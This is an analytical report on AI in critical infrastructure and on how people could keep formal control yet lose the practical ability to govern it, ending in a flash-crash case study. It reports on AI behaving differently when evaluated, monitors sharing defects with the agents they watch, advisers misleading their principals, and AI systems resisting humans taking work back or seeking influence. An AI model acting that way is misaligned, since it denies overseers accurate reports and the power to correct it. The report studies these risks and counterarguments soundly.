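# How AI built into critical infrastructure could leave humans in formal control but unable to govern

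## What it means to keep formal control but lose practical control

Companies, governments and armed forces are building artificial intelligence (AI) into systems that societies depend on, such as power grids, payment networks, supply chains and public offices. One worry is that people could keep every legal right to direct or stop these systems but lose the practical ability to do so, even if no AI rebels.

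The manager of a supermarket chain's food warehouse might have the authority and knowledge to switch off the software that decides what to order, where to store it and which lorry takes it to which shop. But if the clerks who used to plan deliveries left years ago and nobody remembers the paper forms, switching it off could leave two hundred shops without bread the next morning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how an organisation may keep legal authority and physical access yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent backups, staff who still know the work and rehearsed handovers all make stopping the system less disruptive. They do not measure how common the problem is.

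Formal control is the recognised right to direct, change or stop a system. Practical governability is the actual ability of people and institutions to do those things without more expense or disruption than they can bear. The warehouse manager has plenty of formal control but very little practical governability. Fallback capacity is the share of normal service that people can keep up without the automated system. If the remaining staff could load and route 30 of the usual 100 lorries, fallback capacity would be 30 per cent. Withdrawal cost is the time, money and lost service involved in removing the system.

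In this report, critical infrastructure means systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as power, payments, transport, communications and public administration. A country's food distribution qualifies, but a single warehouse does not. A software fault that stops one warehouse can still disrupt national distribution if the rival chains that would have filled the empty shelves run on the same software. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail from one shared cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from propagation, where one failure causes the next, as when a power cut takes down the telephone network. Both can happen in the same incident, but two services failing together does not prove that either caused the other's failure.

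### Rules, learned models and agents

"AI" covers several kinds of software, and much of what people know about dependence on machines comes from software that is not AI.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote. In the warehouse, a rule might be to order more flour when stock falls below 200 sacks. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Its developers train it on years of sales records, and it learns a pattern connecting weather, holidays and prices with demand for flour. Nobody wrote that pattern down, so nobody can simply look it up. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It might detect the coming shortage, ask three mills for quotes, place an order, and reschedule the lorries when the mill replies that it can only deliver on Thursday.

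A system can respond to its surroundings without learning. A thermostat, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, responds to temperature all day under a rule that never changes. Most of an AI system's autonomy comes from the software that executes the model's proposals and from the model's memory, tools and login credentials, rather than from the model itself. A model with read-only access to the stock database can only advise, but the same model can spend money if it has the company's purchasing account. Even with read-only access it can do damage, since staff may act on bad advice.

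Rule-based automation resembles AI mainly in the dependence it creates. A warehouse without clerks is just as stuck with an old rule-based program as with an AI agent. Rule-based programs tend to be easier to understand, because a programmer can in principle read the rules and find out why the flour order went wrong, though this is hard in practice when the program has a million lines.

### Five conditions for practical governability

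For people to govern a system in practice, five conditions have to hold.

1. They can see what the system does. The manager needs to know which orders the software has placed, and soon enough for the knowledge to be useful.
2. They understand it well enough to judge. A screen full of orders is no help to someone who cannot tell a sensible one from a mistake.
3. They have time to act. If lorries leave within a minute of each decision, a review that takes an hour comes too late.
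4. They have means that work. The switch has to stop the whole process, including orders that suppliers have already accepted and other programs that act on the output.
5. They can bear the cost of stopping. This depends on fallback capacity and withdrawal cost, and it is where the warehouse manager comes unstuck.

No single work gives the list in this form, and it is a working arrangement, not an established standard. Most of it comes from Sienicki and Sienicki, who say that people responsible for a system need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping it. Even with all three, they may still lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The rest comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which describes control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, any part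 of which can fail while the others work.

Two accidents that Chin and colleagues cite show why it helps to distinguish seeing from understanding. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and gave the crew unreliable readings, which is a failure of seeing. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the driving system of an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, which is a failure of understanding.

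The same separation matters when the overseer is an institution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts two reasons why an overseer may not understand a system. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If a court forced the company to disclose the method, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. Disclosure is not enough for the most capable recent models. Some detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to their weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and training logs does not solve the problem. The contrast shows that disclosure only sometimes helps people understand a system. Rost also proposes a wider pattern, in which the kind of opacity changes as systems outgrow their overseers. This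 remains a hypothesis, because Rost was the only rater of the six governance arrangements studied and concedes that the sample cannot separate the effect of capable systems from the effect of weak institutions.

The five conditions do not require a person to approve every action. An automatic spending cap on the warehouse's purchasing agent, for example, works at once, before anyone has understood what went wrong, and gives people time to find out. Sienicki and Sienicki allow such limits, along with narrow permissions and tested emergency procedures, but they do not accept a named reviewer as proof of control. If the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome, approval becomes "largely formal".

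### Control by whom, and over what

Arguments about "losing control" often stall because the parties have different people and different stakes in mind. Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Whoever sets the goals (a person, a firm, a state) needs four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with whatever arises in the environment, and subordinate parts whose goals do not conflict with the main one.

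On this account, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company can be in control of getting parcels delivered on time even though its drivers steer the lorries. If one lorry skids off the road, its driver has lost control, but the company can send another. If an earthquake puts most of the drivers out of action, the company has lost control too. Another example from this account is the *Titanic*, which would probably have reached New York with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. The captain lost the ship and his life. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but still achieved the goals that mattered most to them, staying alive and getting to America.

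In the warehouse example, the manager has lost control of tomorrow's deliveries. The supermarket chain's board may well keep control over which software it uses two years from now, provided it starts hiring and planning soon. The government can presumably still ration bread. Anyone who claims that humans have lost control of a piece of infrastructure should say which humans have lost control, and of what.

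Practical control was never complete, so its loss should be judged against what people could do before. Some social theorists hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex system such as a political order, never command it, which would mean nobody had this control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply, rightly it seems, that people have enough control if they can observe how a system works and shape its conditions to reliably get the results they want, much as a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep.

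However, the definition is so broad that a thermostat too weak for a blizzard counts as a loss of control, and according to the paper, such losses have existed for a long time. The definition also includes cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it, such as when a court receives more machine-written evidence than it can handle. This breadth usefully widens the subject, but it means we can infer little about how serious a loss of control was from the fact that it occurred.

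### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The capacity requirement has an exact version in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Ashby (1956) presents it as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, for regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the outcome R wanted. In a water bath, for example, the thermostat is R, and D is anything that disturbs the temperature, such as a cold draught or an icy object dropped into the water.

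Ashby then restricts the game to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. The same response to two different disturbances therefore always produces two different outcomes, so R cannot keep the outcome constant by repeating one response. Suppose there are 16 disturbances (the rows) and R has 4 responses (the columns). Each outcome appears at most once per column, and so at most four times in the table, which means R can produce it for at most four disturbances. Across all 16 disturbances, R must therefore accept at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 different outcomes, however well it plays.

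"Variety" is Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities, and it is convenient to count it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. If the 16 disturbances are equally likely they carry 4 bits of variety. Four responses supply at most 2 bits. At least 4 − 2 = 2 bits are left over in the outcomes, which is four outcomes again. In general,

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

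Having four possible outcomes is a problem only if some of them are unacceptable. If only one is acceptable, the overseer can achieve it for at most four of the 16 disturbances. Doubling the overseer's responses to eight reduces the minimum number of outcomes to two.

Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how a table can be filled in, so no new invention will overturn it, but it applies only where the table represents the world fairly. R has to know the disturbance before moving, which is the seeing condition again. Each disturbance also has to need its own response, and often it doesn't. For example, a warehouse that holds a week's stock can absorb many late deliveries without anyone having to act. Ashby's extension covers this case, known as buffering. If each response gives the same outcome for two disturbances instead of one, the minimum in the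 example falls to 16 ÷ (2 × 4) = 2 outcomes, or 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit.

In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn warn that people often quote a stronger version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. That version ignores buffering and does not hold in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. Having more actions does not guarantee success either. In one of Ashby's tables, the regulator R has four moves but can never obtain outcome c, because c does not appear in the table.

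Nobody has a full list of the ways a payment network or power grid can fail, so we can't use Ashby's law of requisite variety to calculate how many responses an overseer of critical infrastructure needs. But the law does imply that an overseer with fewer responses can handle fewer kinds of fault. An overseer who can only leave a system on or switch it off has very little control over a system with thousands of distinct faults, unless buffers absorb most of them.

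The usual remedy is more automation. A monitoring program can watch every order the warehouse software places and hold a different response ready for each kind of fault. Ashby also describes this arrangement, in which a controller chooses the target and a regulator "must obey" and deal with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome without ever handling a disturbance. This is the only practical way for a few people to supervise a fast system with many parts. But the overseer's wider range of responses now depends on the monitor. If the monitor fails, the overseer is back to four responses, perhaps with less practice at using them. If the monitor is itself a learned system, somebody has to see and understand what it does as well. And if one supplier's model runs both the purchasing agent and its monitor, a single defect may keep the monitor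 from detecting the mistakes the agent is making, which would be a common-mode failure in the safeguard.

### Unable or unwilling

When nobody stops a system that is doing harm, it may be that nobody could, or that somebody could and chose not to. Chin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for systems of every kind, between what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) and what it will do in operation (its effective variety). For example, a heater that is powerful enough for a blizzard, but that its owner has capped to save fuel, may leave a room just as cold as a heater that is too small. The room feels the same either way, but the small heater needs replacing, while the capped one only needs a new setting.

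The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a fairly clear case of unwillingness. Engineers had identified the risk that rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, went ahead. They knew about the risk and had the authority to delay the launch. The case of the Swiss air force in 2014 is less clear. It operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside them, it had to call on the French and the Italians. Switzerland was unable to respond with its own aircraft at that hour because of an earlier choice about when to operate. Many failures of control in organisations probably happen this way, when a decision about money or convenience later leaves the organisation unable to act.

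The line between being unwilling and being unable to stop a system blurs as the consequences of stopping it get worse. If switching off faulty warehouse software would make bread arrive a day late, a manager who leaves it running is unwilling to stop it. If switching it off would empty shelves for a month and bankrupt the company, "unwilling" no longer seems the right word, even though the switch works perfectly. No formula fixes the point where one becomes the other. A rough test is whether the manager would have stopped the software if someone else had agreed to cover the losses. If so, the organisation was able to stop it, and the obstacle was money. If no sum of money could have produced trained clerks by the next morning, the organisation was unable. The answer can also differ between a company and a government, because a national government may be able to afford losses that would ruin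 a warehouse.

Unwillingness and inability to switch off an AI system also call for different remedies. A better off switch won't help if managers refuse to use it, and a legal order to use it won't help a firm that has no other way to deliver food. Unwillingness can also become inability. An organisation that declines every year to rehearse working without its software loses the people who could have done so, and those who remain may lose the skill. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", a question that applies to whole societies as much as to firms. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces their work and judgement. It concerns what happens if delegation stops being reversible in many places at once.

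## The argument that dependence on AI could end human control, and the case against it

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that people can always criticise what a machine does, but if it works much faster than they do, the criticism may come too late to matter. A driver who takes a second to react may hit the wall before touching the brake. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

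In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked the question about whole societies rather than single machines. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technology they have. For example, a town might build roads so that people can drive to the shops, and later move the shops to suit the roads. Residents can still vote, but living there without a car is now much harder.

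*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) applied the worry to machine learning. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to be best at goals that people can easily measure. Reported crimes, for example, are easier to count than actual crimes, so a system trained to reduce the count may discourage victims from coming forward. People would fix the early cases, but the fixes would eventually get too complicated for unaided human reasoning. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many would be getting richer. In the worst version, some systems seek influence for themselves, and generals give an order and nothing happens. This is Christiano's picture of what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

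Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a similar story about companies. Competing firms buy software that manages their staff, and firms that refuse fall behind. The most automated firms trade with each other faster than banks can handle, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the firms threaten their survival, they depend on those firms for basic needs and nobody can stop the firms.

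Critch calls this network of firms the "production web". He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the web to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one AI company might likewise achieve little, so he suggests easing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safer. The stories show that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending harm, but we can't judge from them how likely it is.

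### The six claims behind gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this kind of story into an argument that critics can attack one premise at a time. In shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
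3. If the systems need people less, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can worsen the problems in another.
6. If many of them drift away from what people want, especially together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

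Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system gives humans what they want. Explicit alignment comes from things people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and customers mostly have money because employers need their work. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. Governments also have a reason not to treat their people too badly, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Most of these protections are easy to overlook because nobody designed them.

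The paper's best evidence for implicit alignment is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs less from its citizens, and political scientists have found that it tends to be more independent of them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, which she contrasts with decisive risk, where a single abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each does limited damage, but together they weaken society until some shock brings it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario that could instead end with power stations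 and payment networks that work very well but no longer serve people.

### How dependence could build up

Neither account is mainly about infrastructure. Several things have to happen between a company adopting AI and nobody being able to govern the food supply, and competition usually comes first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes managers who hand over decisions without wanting to surrender authority, because a firm that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a clerk takes years to train. The firm must also pay the clerk a minimum wage and pay payroll taxes, and few equivalent requirements apply to the software.

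#### The adoption game

Suppose two supermarket chains, firms A and B, each employ clerks who could run deliveries on paper if the software failed. Each firm can keep this manual reserve or drop it to save money. The numbers are illustrative annual profits, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps its reserve | B drops its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its reserve** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A drops its reserve** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

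If B keeps its reserve clerks, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its clerks, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 7 by keeping them. A therefore earns more by dropping its clerks, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop them and earn 8 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both managers are choosing sensibly, and telling them about the risk wouldn't change what they earn from each choice.

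A binding rule changes the payoffs. If a regulator fines any firm 3 for not keeping a reserve of clerks, a firm that drops its reserve alone earns 9 instead of 12, and if both firms drop theirs, each earns 5. A firm now earns more by keeping its reserve, whether the other firm keeps its own (10 against 9) or drops it (7 against 5). Both firms therefore keep their clerks and earn 10 each, with no fine to pay. Since both gain from the restriction, an industry might even ask for such a rule.

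The fine has to exceed 2, the most a firm can gain by dropping its reserve of clerks. With a fine of 1.5, a firm still does better to drop its reserve if its rival keeps its own (10.5 against 10), but does better to keep it if its rival has dropped its own (7 against 6.5), so the stable outcome is that exactly one firm keeps its clerks. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to exceed 4.

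Firms that compete year after year might keep their reserves without a regulator. Suppose each of two firms keeps its reserve until the other drops its own, and then drops its reserve for good. The first firm to drop its reserve gains 2 that year and loses 2 every year afterwards, so keeping the reserve is at least as profitable as long as each year's profit counts for at least half as much as the previous year's. But this only works if each firm can see whether the other has kept its reserve, and a firm can easily cut its reserve of clerks without the other noticing.

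The game also assumes that a firm saves money by dropping the reserve. If failures would cost a firm without clerks more than 2 a year on average, the firm would keep its clerks even without a rule. The trap is most likely where failures are rare and where other people, such as shoppers who can't get bread, bear most of the loss.

#### From faster trading to lost skills

As more firms adopt AI, business speeds up. Once the mills use AI agents that answer a request for a quote within a second, a chain that waits an hour for a clerk's approval will miss the cheap flour. The chain can still have a person approve each purchase, but the delay now costs it money every day. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "self-reinforcing dependence", in which firms need more and more AI to keep up with the pace of AI-managed operations. They expect systems that start with emails and paperwork to later run whole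 departments and supply chains.

People then rebuild the surroundings to suit the machines. The mills close their telephone order desks, the warehouse narrows its aisles for robots, and the bank stops accepting paper invoices. Critch's digital currencies similarly remove slow banks and the records that auditors used. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could make the law so complicated that citizens can't use it without AI. After enough of these changes, even a clerk who remembered the old job perfectly couldn't do it, because there would be no order desks left to call.

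Skills may disappear before software is ready to replace them. If young people expect AI to take over delivery planning in five years, few will train for it now and few employers will pay to teach them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It reinforces itself, because a shortage of planners gives employers another reason to buy the software. If the forecast is wrong, employers who stopped training people because of it will have no planners and no system that can do their work.

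#### Why stopping gets more expensive

The cost of stopping depends on fallback capacity and on how long it takes to restore normal service. Suppose a day's deliveries are worth £1 million. With 80 per cent fallback capacity, a seven-day stoppage loses 0.2 × 7 × £1 million = £1.4 million. With 30 per cent, it loses £4.9 million. If the trained staff have also gone, so that restoring normal service takes 60 days, the loss is £42 million. This is 30 times the first loss, because the share of service lost is three and a half times as large, the delay is about eight and a half times as long, and the two multiply.

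Hendrycks and colleagues call the stage where people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse "irreversible entanglement". By then, livelihoods depend on processes that nobody can easily undo, and people have lost the skills to take over. Countries also have a military reason to keep AI, since one that removed it from its armed forces while its rivals kept theirs would be weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues think entanglement could result from many small decisions that each saved time or money and seemed sensible when made.

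Links between sectors make it harder for any one organization to stop relying on AI. A retail chain can retrain its clerks, but it still needs mills that take orders by phone and a bank that accepts paper records. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a political obstacle, which is that companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits, much as the tobacco industry did for decades.

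Most of these steps have happened somewhere with ordinary automation, but the full sequence, in which a whole society goes through every step and nobody can turn back, is a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it without measuring any part of it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws it as a causal chain from capable AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live, and assigns no probabilities. Chin usefully points out that the hazard that starts the chain is AI that is good at many tasks. Most people want such AI, so most of the prevention has to happen later in the chain, in how societies use it.

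### Testing the premises

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that economies and governments mostly serve people, and they mention human trafficking as a market that serves some people's demands by abusing others. They also admit that researchers lack an outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members, which makes it difficult to say how much people have to lose or to notice when they start losing it.

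The premise that institutions have needed people has better support than the premise that this need keeps them decent. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. The second premise is harder to show because nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need people. Rentier states come closest, and they don't all behave alike. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Defenders can reply that Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it never fully tested the second premise.

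Institutions that need people less may not automatically listen to them less. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians court them. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and the state needs those workers. In a country where hardly anyone's work mattered, people would have only explicit protections left, such as votes and courts, and nobody knows whether those would be enough.

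The argument also assumes that institutions will need people less. Earlier machines generally left people other work to move into, and even with a calculator, someone had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it may compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. If they are wrong, the argument is much weaker for society as a whole, though a single warehouse could still lose its clerks.

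The fourth premise, that AI would pursue bad incentives more effectively, seems to me the easiest to reverse. Markets also reward cheap food and medicines that work, and AI would presumably pursue those rewards more effectively too. So the premise is a reason to expect larger effects, both good and bad, but it doesn't establish which will be greater. Christiano's point about measurement is some reason to expect the bad effects to be greater, since a company can usually measure its sales more easily than whether its customers are better off.

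Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between institutions as indifferent to human values, but this means that these links, too, can help people as well as harm them. Tobacco companies influenced governments, but governments later taxed and restricted tobacco. Their stronger argument is that fixing a problem in one place can move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. People would have an income, but they would rely on the government for it, and the government would no longer depend on taxing their wages.

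The last premise is the biggest leap. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could last a long time without becoming absolute, and would become absolute only if nothing corrected the drift. The most detailed criticism of the argument focuses on that condition.

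### Would people resist?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that amplifies risks, but almost no negative feedback, which slows a process as it grows. He calls this technological determinism, because the technology develops more or less by itself and society follows. He instead describes several social mechanisms that could lead to different outcomes.

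One is how people interpret a technology. They react to what they believe about it, and their reactions have real effects even when the belief is wrong. If customers think a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people might turn against AI because they blame it for lay-offs that bad management caused.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. Jedlička sees early equivalents in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Many of those affected now are highly skilled professionals, unlike most earlier workers who lost out to machines, and they may be better at organising. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose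 jobs and profits depend on AI, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy.

Institutions also make countries develop differently. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and its decision shaped the network from then on. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI to have similarly lasting effects, with the European Union, China and the United States each taking a different approach. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform or global.

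His last group of mechanisms is psychological. Some people, especially children, may become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may feel that a machine is limiting their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance. Both responses could add to the political conflict.

Together these lead to what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He thinks upheaval could come before a technological singularity (a sudden leap in AI's abilities), rather than after it as is usually assumed, because people could become so convinced the leap is coming that they change the course of AI before it arrives. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they could therefore keep it from coming true.

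This is a serious objection to any version of the argument in which people lose control without noticing or trying to stop it, but it is partly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic procedures, and they believe people can still intervene. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, and even expected some states to slow AI down considerably. He doubted these efforts would succeed, because those states would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

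The historical examples also give Jedlička's argument only limited support. The Luddites resisted, but he acknowledges that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. Britain has not reversed its choice of railway gauge. If early choices are that hard to undo, lock-in supports the worry about irreversible dependence at least as much as it supports branching futures.

A successful revolt would also face the shortage of trained clerks, which no government order could fix quickly. Resistance is therefore much more useful early, while there is still an older system to go back to. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He doesn't claim to offer a predictive model.

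### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the argument on different grounds. They think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Building products from a new method takes longer than inventing it, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Regulation slows adoption further in areas where mistakes can kill people.

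Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are many ways to control AI between having a human approve everything and building an AI that nobody needs to check. Engineers can audit a system before use, monitor it, give it only the permissions it needs, and install circuit breakers that cut it off when it misbehaves. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control.

The reply to the objection about speed is that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI spread slowly. The factory example may even support the disempowerment argument. Electrification was slow because owners were rebuilding their factories around it, and that rebuilding made returning to steam so unattractive. Slow adoption gives people decades to maintain alternatives, but it also makes each year's loss of skill easy to ignore.

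The point about safeguards is harder to answer. Automatic limits, such as the spending cap on the warehouse's purchasing agent, address much of Wiener's worry. But a cap can't plan deliveries once it has tripped, so someone still has to provide fallback capacity. Regulators in aviation or nuclear power can require it, and their rules serve the same purpose as the fine in the adoption game. I expect Narayanan and Kapoor to be closest to right in those industries and furthest from right about the office software that runs a wholesaler or a payroll, where firms can often drop their fallback capacity without anyone's permission.

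### Systems that nobody fully understands

People have long lived with systems that no one person understands. No individual knows everything involved in getting coffee from a farm to a café. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain. People stayed in control despite these gaps in understanding, so relying on an opaque AI model would not necessarily end that control.

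Every part of the coffee trade has someone who understands it. A marine engineer can repair a ship that breaks down, even if she knows nothing about roasting. This knowledge is spread across thousands of people, who can also object or walk out. If a learned model orders too much flour, there may be no one who can explain why, and if it has replaced the people around it, there may be no one left to object.

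Aspirin is a better example for the sceptics, since for decades nobody understood how it worked. Doctors could still see its effects, compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, and tell a patient to stop taking it. So a lack of understanding does not by itself mean a loss of control. Not understanding something becomes much more dangerous when people also can't observe the results in time or can't stop without serious harm.

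### Could AI advisers restore control?

If AI makes the world too fast and complicated for people, perhaps AI can also help them keep up. An AI adviser could read every transaction overnight and explain to a regulator the few that matter. If each citizen had a loyal AI delegate, a more automated society might even respond to ordinary people better than today's does. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their own proposals.

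Their reservation is that loyal systems can still produce a bad result together. In the adoption game, each firm could consult a perfectly honest adviser that aimed only to increase that firm's profits, and both advisers would recommend dropping the reserve. Better advice helps only if the advisers can also negotiate a binding agreement, which is possible and might be one of their most valuable uses.

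It's also hard to tell whether an adviser is loyal. Christiano pictured investors surrounded by advisers who falsely persuade them that they are changing the world. A person who no longer understands the subject can't easily spot this, and a second AI adviser helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

If the advisers really are loyal and competent, they would do much to help people see what a system is doing, understand it and have time to respond. They might also design a good plan for winding the system down, or run a separate backup. But someone has to pay for that backup and build it before the emergency.

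### Dependence, loss of governability and permanent loss

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that people depend on AI, meaning that they would lose a lot without it. A stronger claim is that they can no longer govern it in practice. The strongest is that they could never regain that ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison illustrates dependence well, but people still govern power grids. Engineers disconnect a faulty line while the rest keeps running, and governments replace coal plants with wind farms over twenty years. A system can be too important to switch off and still be easy enough to change. Anyone who claims that a society can no longer govern an AI system in practice therefore has to show both that a sudden shutdown would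 do harm and that the society can't repair, limit or replace the system piece by piece.

The damage from withdrawing AI could explain why nobody can stop using it today, but a permanent loss of control would also require that nobody could ever rebuild the ability to work without it. The supermarket chain that can't run its warehouse by hand tomorrow could hire and train clerks and persuade the mills to reopen their phone lines, perhaps within a year or two. Rebuilding might take a whole country ten years and a great deal of money, so the loss of control would be long and dangerous, but not permanent.

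Something would have to keep blocking the rebuilding. Competition could block it if every country that retrained its people fell behind those that didn't. People whose livelihoods depend on the system could also block it. In one of Critch's stories, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. These obstacles are serious, but treaties sometimes restrain competition and political coalitions break up, so neither obstacle has to be permanent.

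The AI systems themselves might be a more lasting obstacle. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, which together would be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from taking the work back. By then, he said, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI and would not want the change reversed. Human extinction, which is how Critch's stories end, would also be permanent.

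The case for permanent loss assumes that AI could run an economy without people and would resist them or let them die out. The case for dependence needs neither assumption. Critch, in a later statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is one researcher's judgement, and no data on today's infrastructure could confirm or refute it. Loss of governability is easier to investigate. An inspector can ask the staff of a bank, port or ministry to run it for a day without the software, and measure how much of the normal work gets done.

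## Finance: the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and AI trading

Computers have traded faster than people can follow for well over a decade, so finance has a long record of what happens when supervisors are too slow. Two of its best-documented accidents, the 2010 flash crash and the 2012 failure of the broker Knight Capital, involved rule-based automation rather than learned systems. They still matter for AI because in both cases people had the authority to stop machines that acted much faster than they did.

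### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

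At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm chose to have a program manage the sale rather than a person. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

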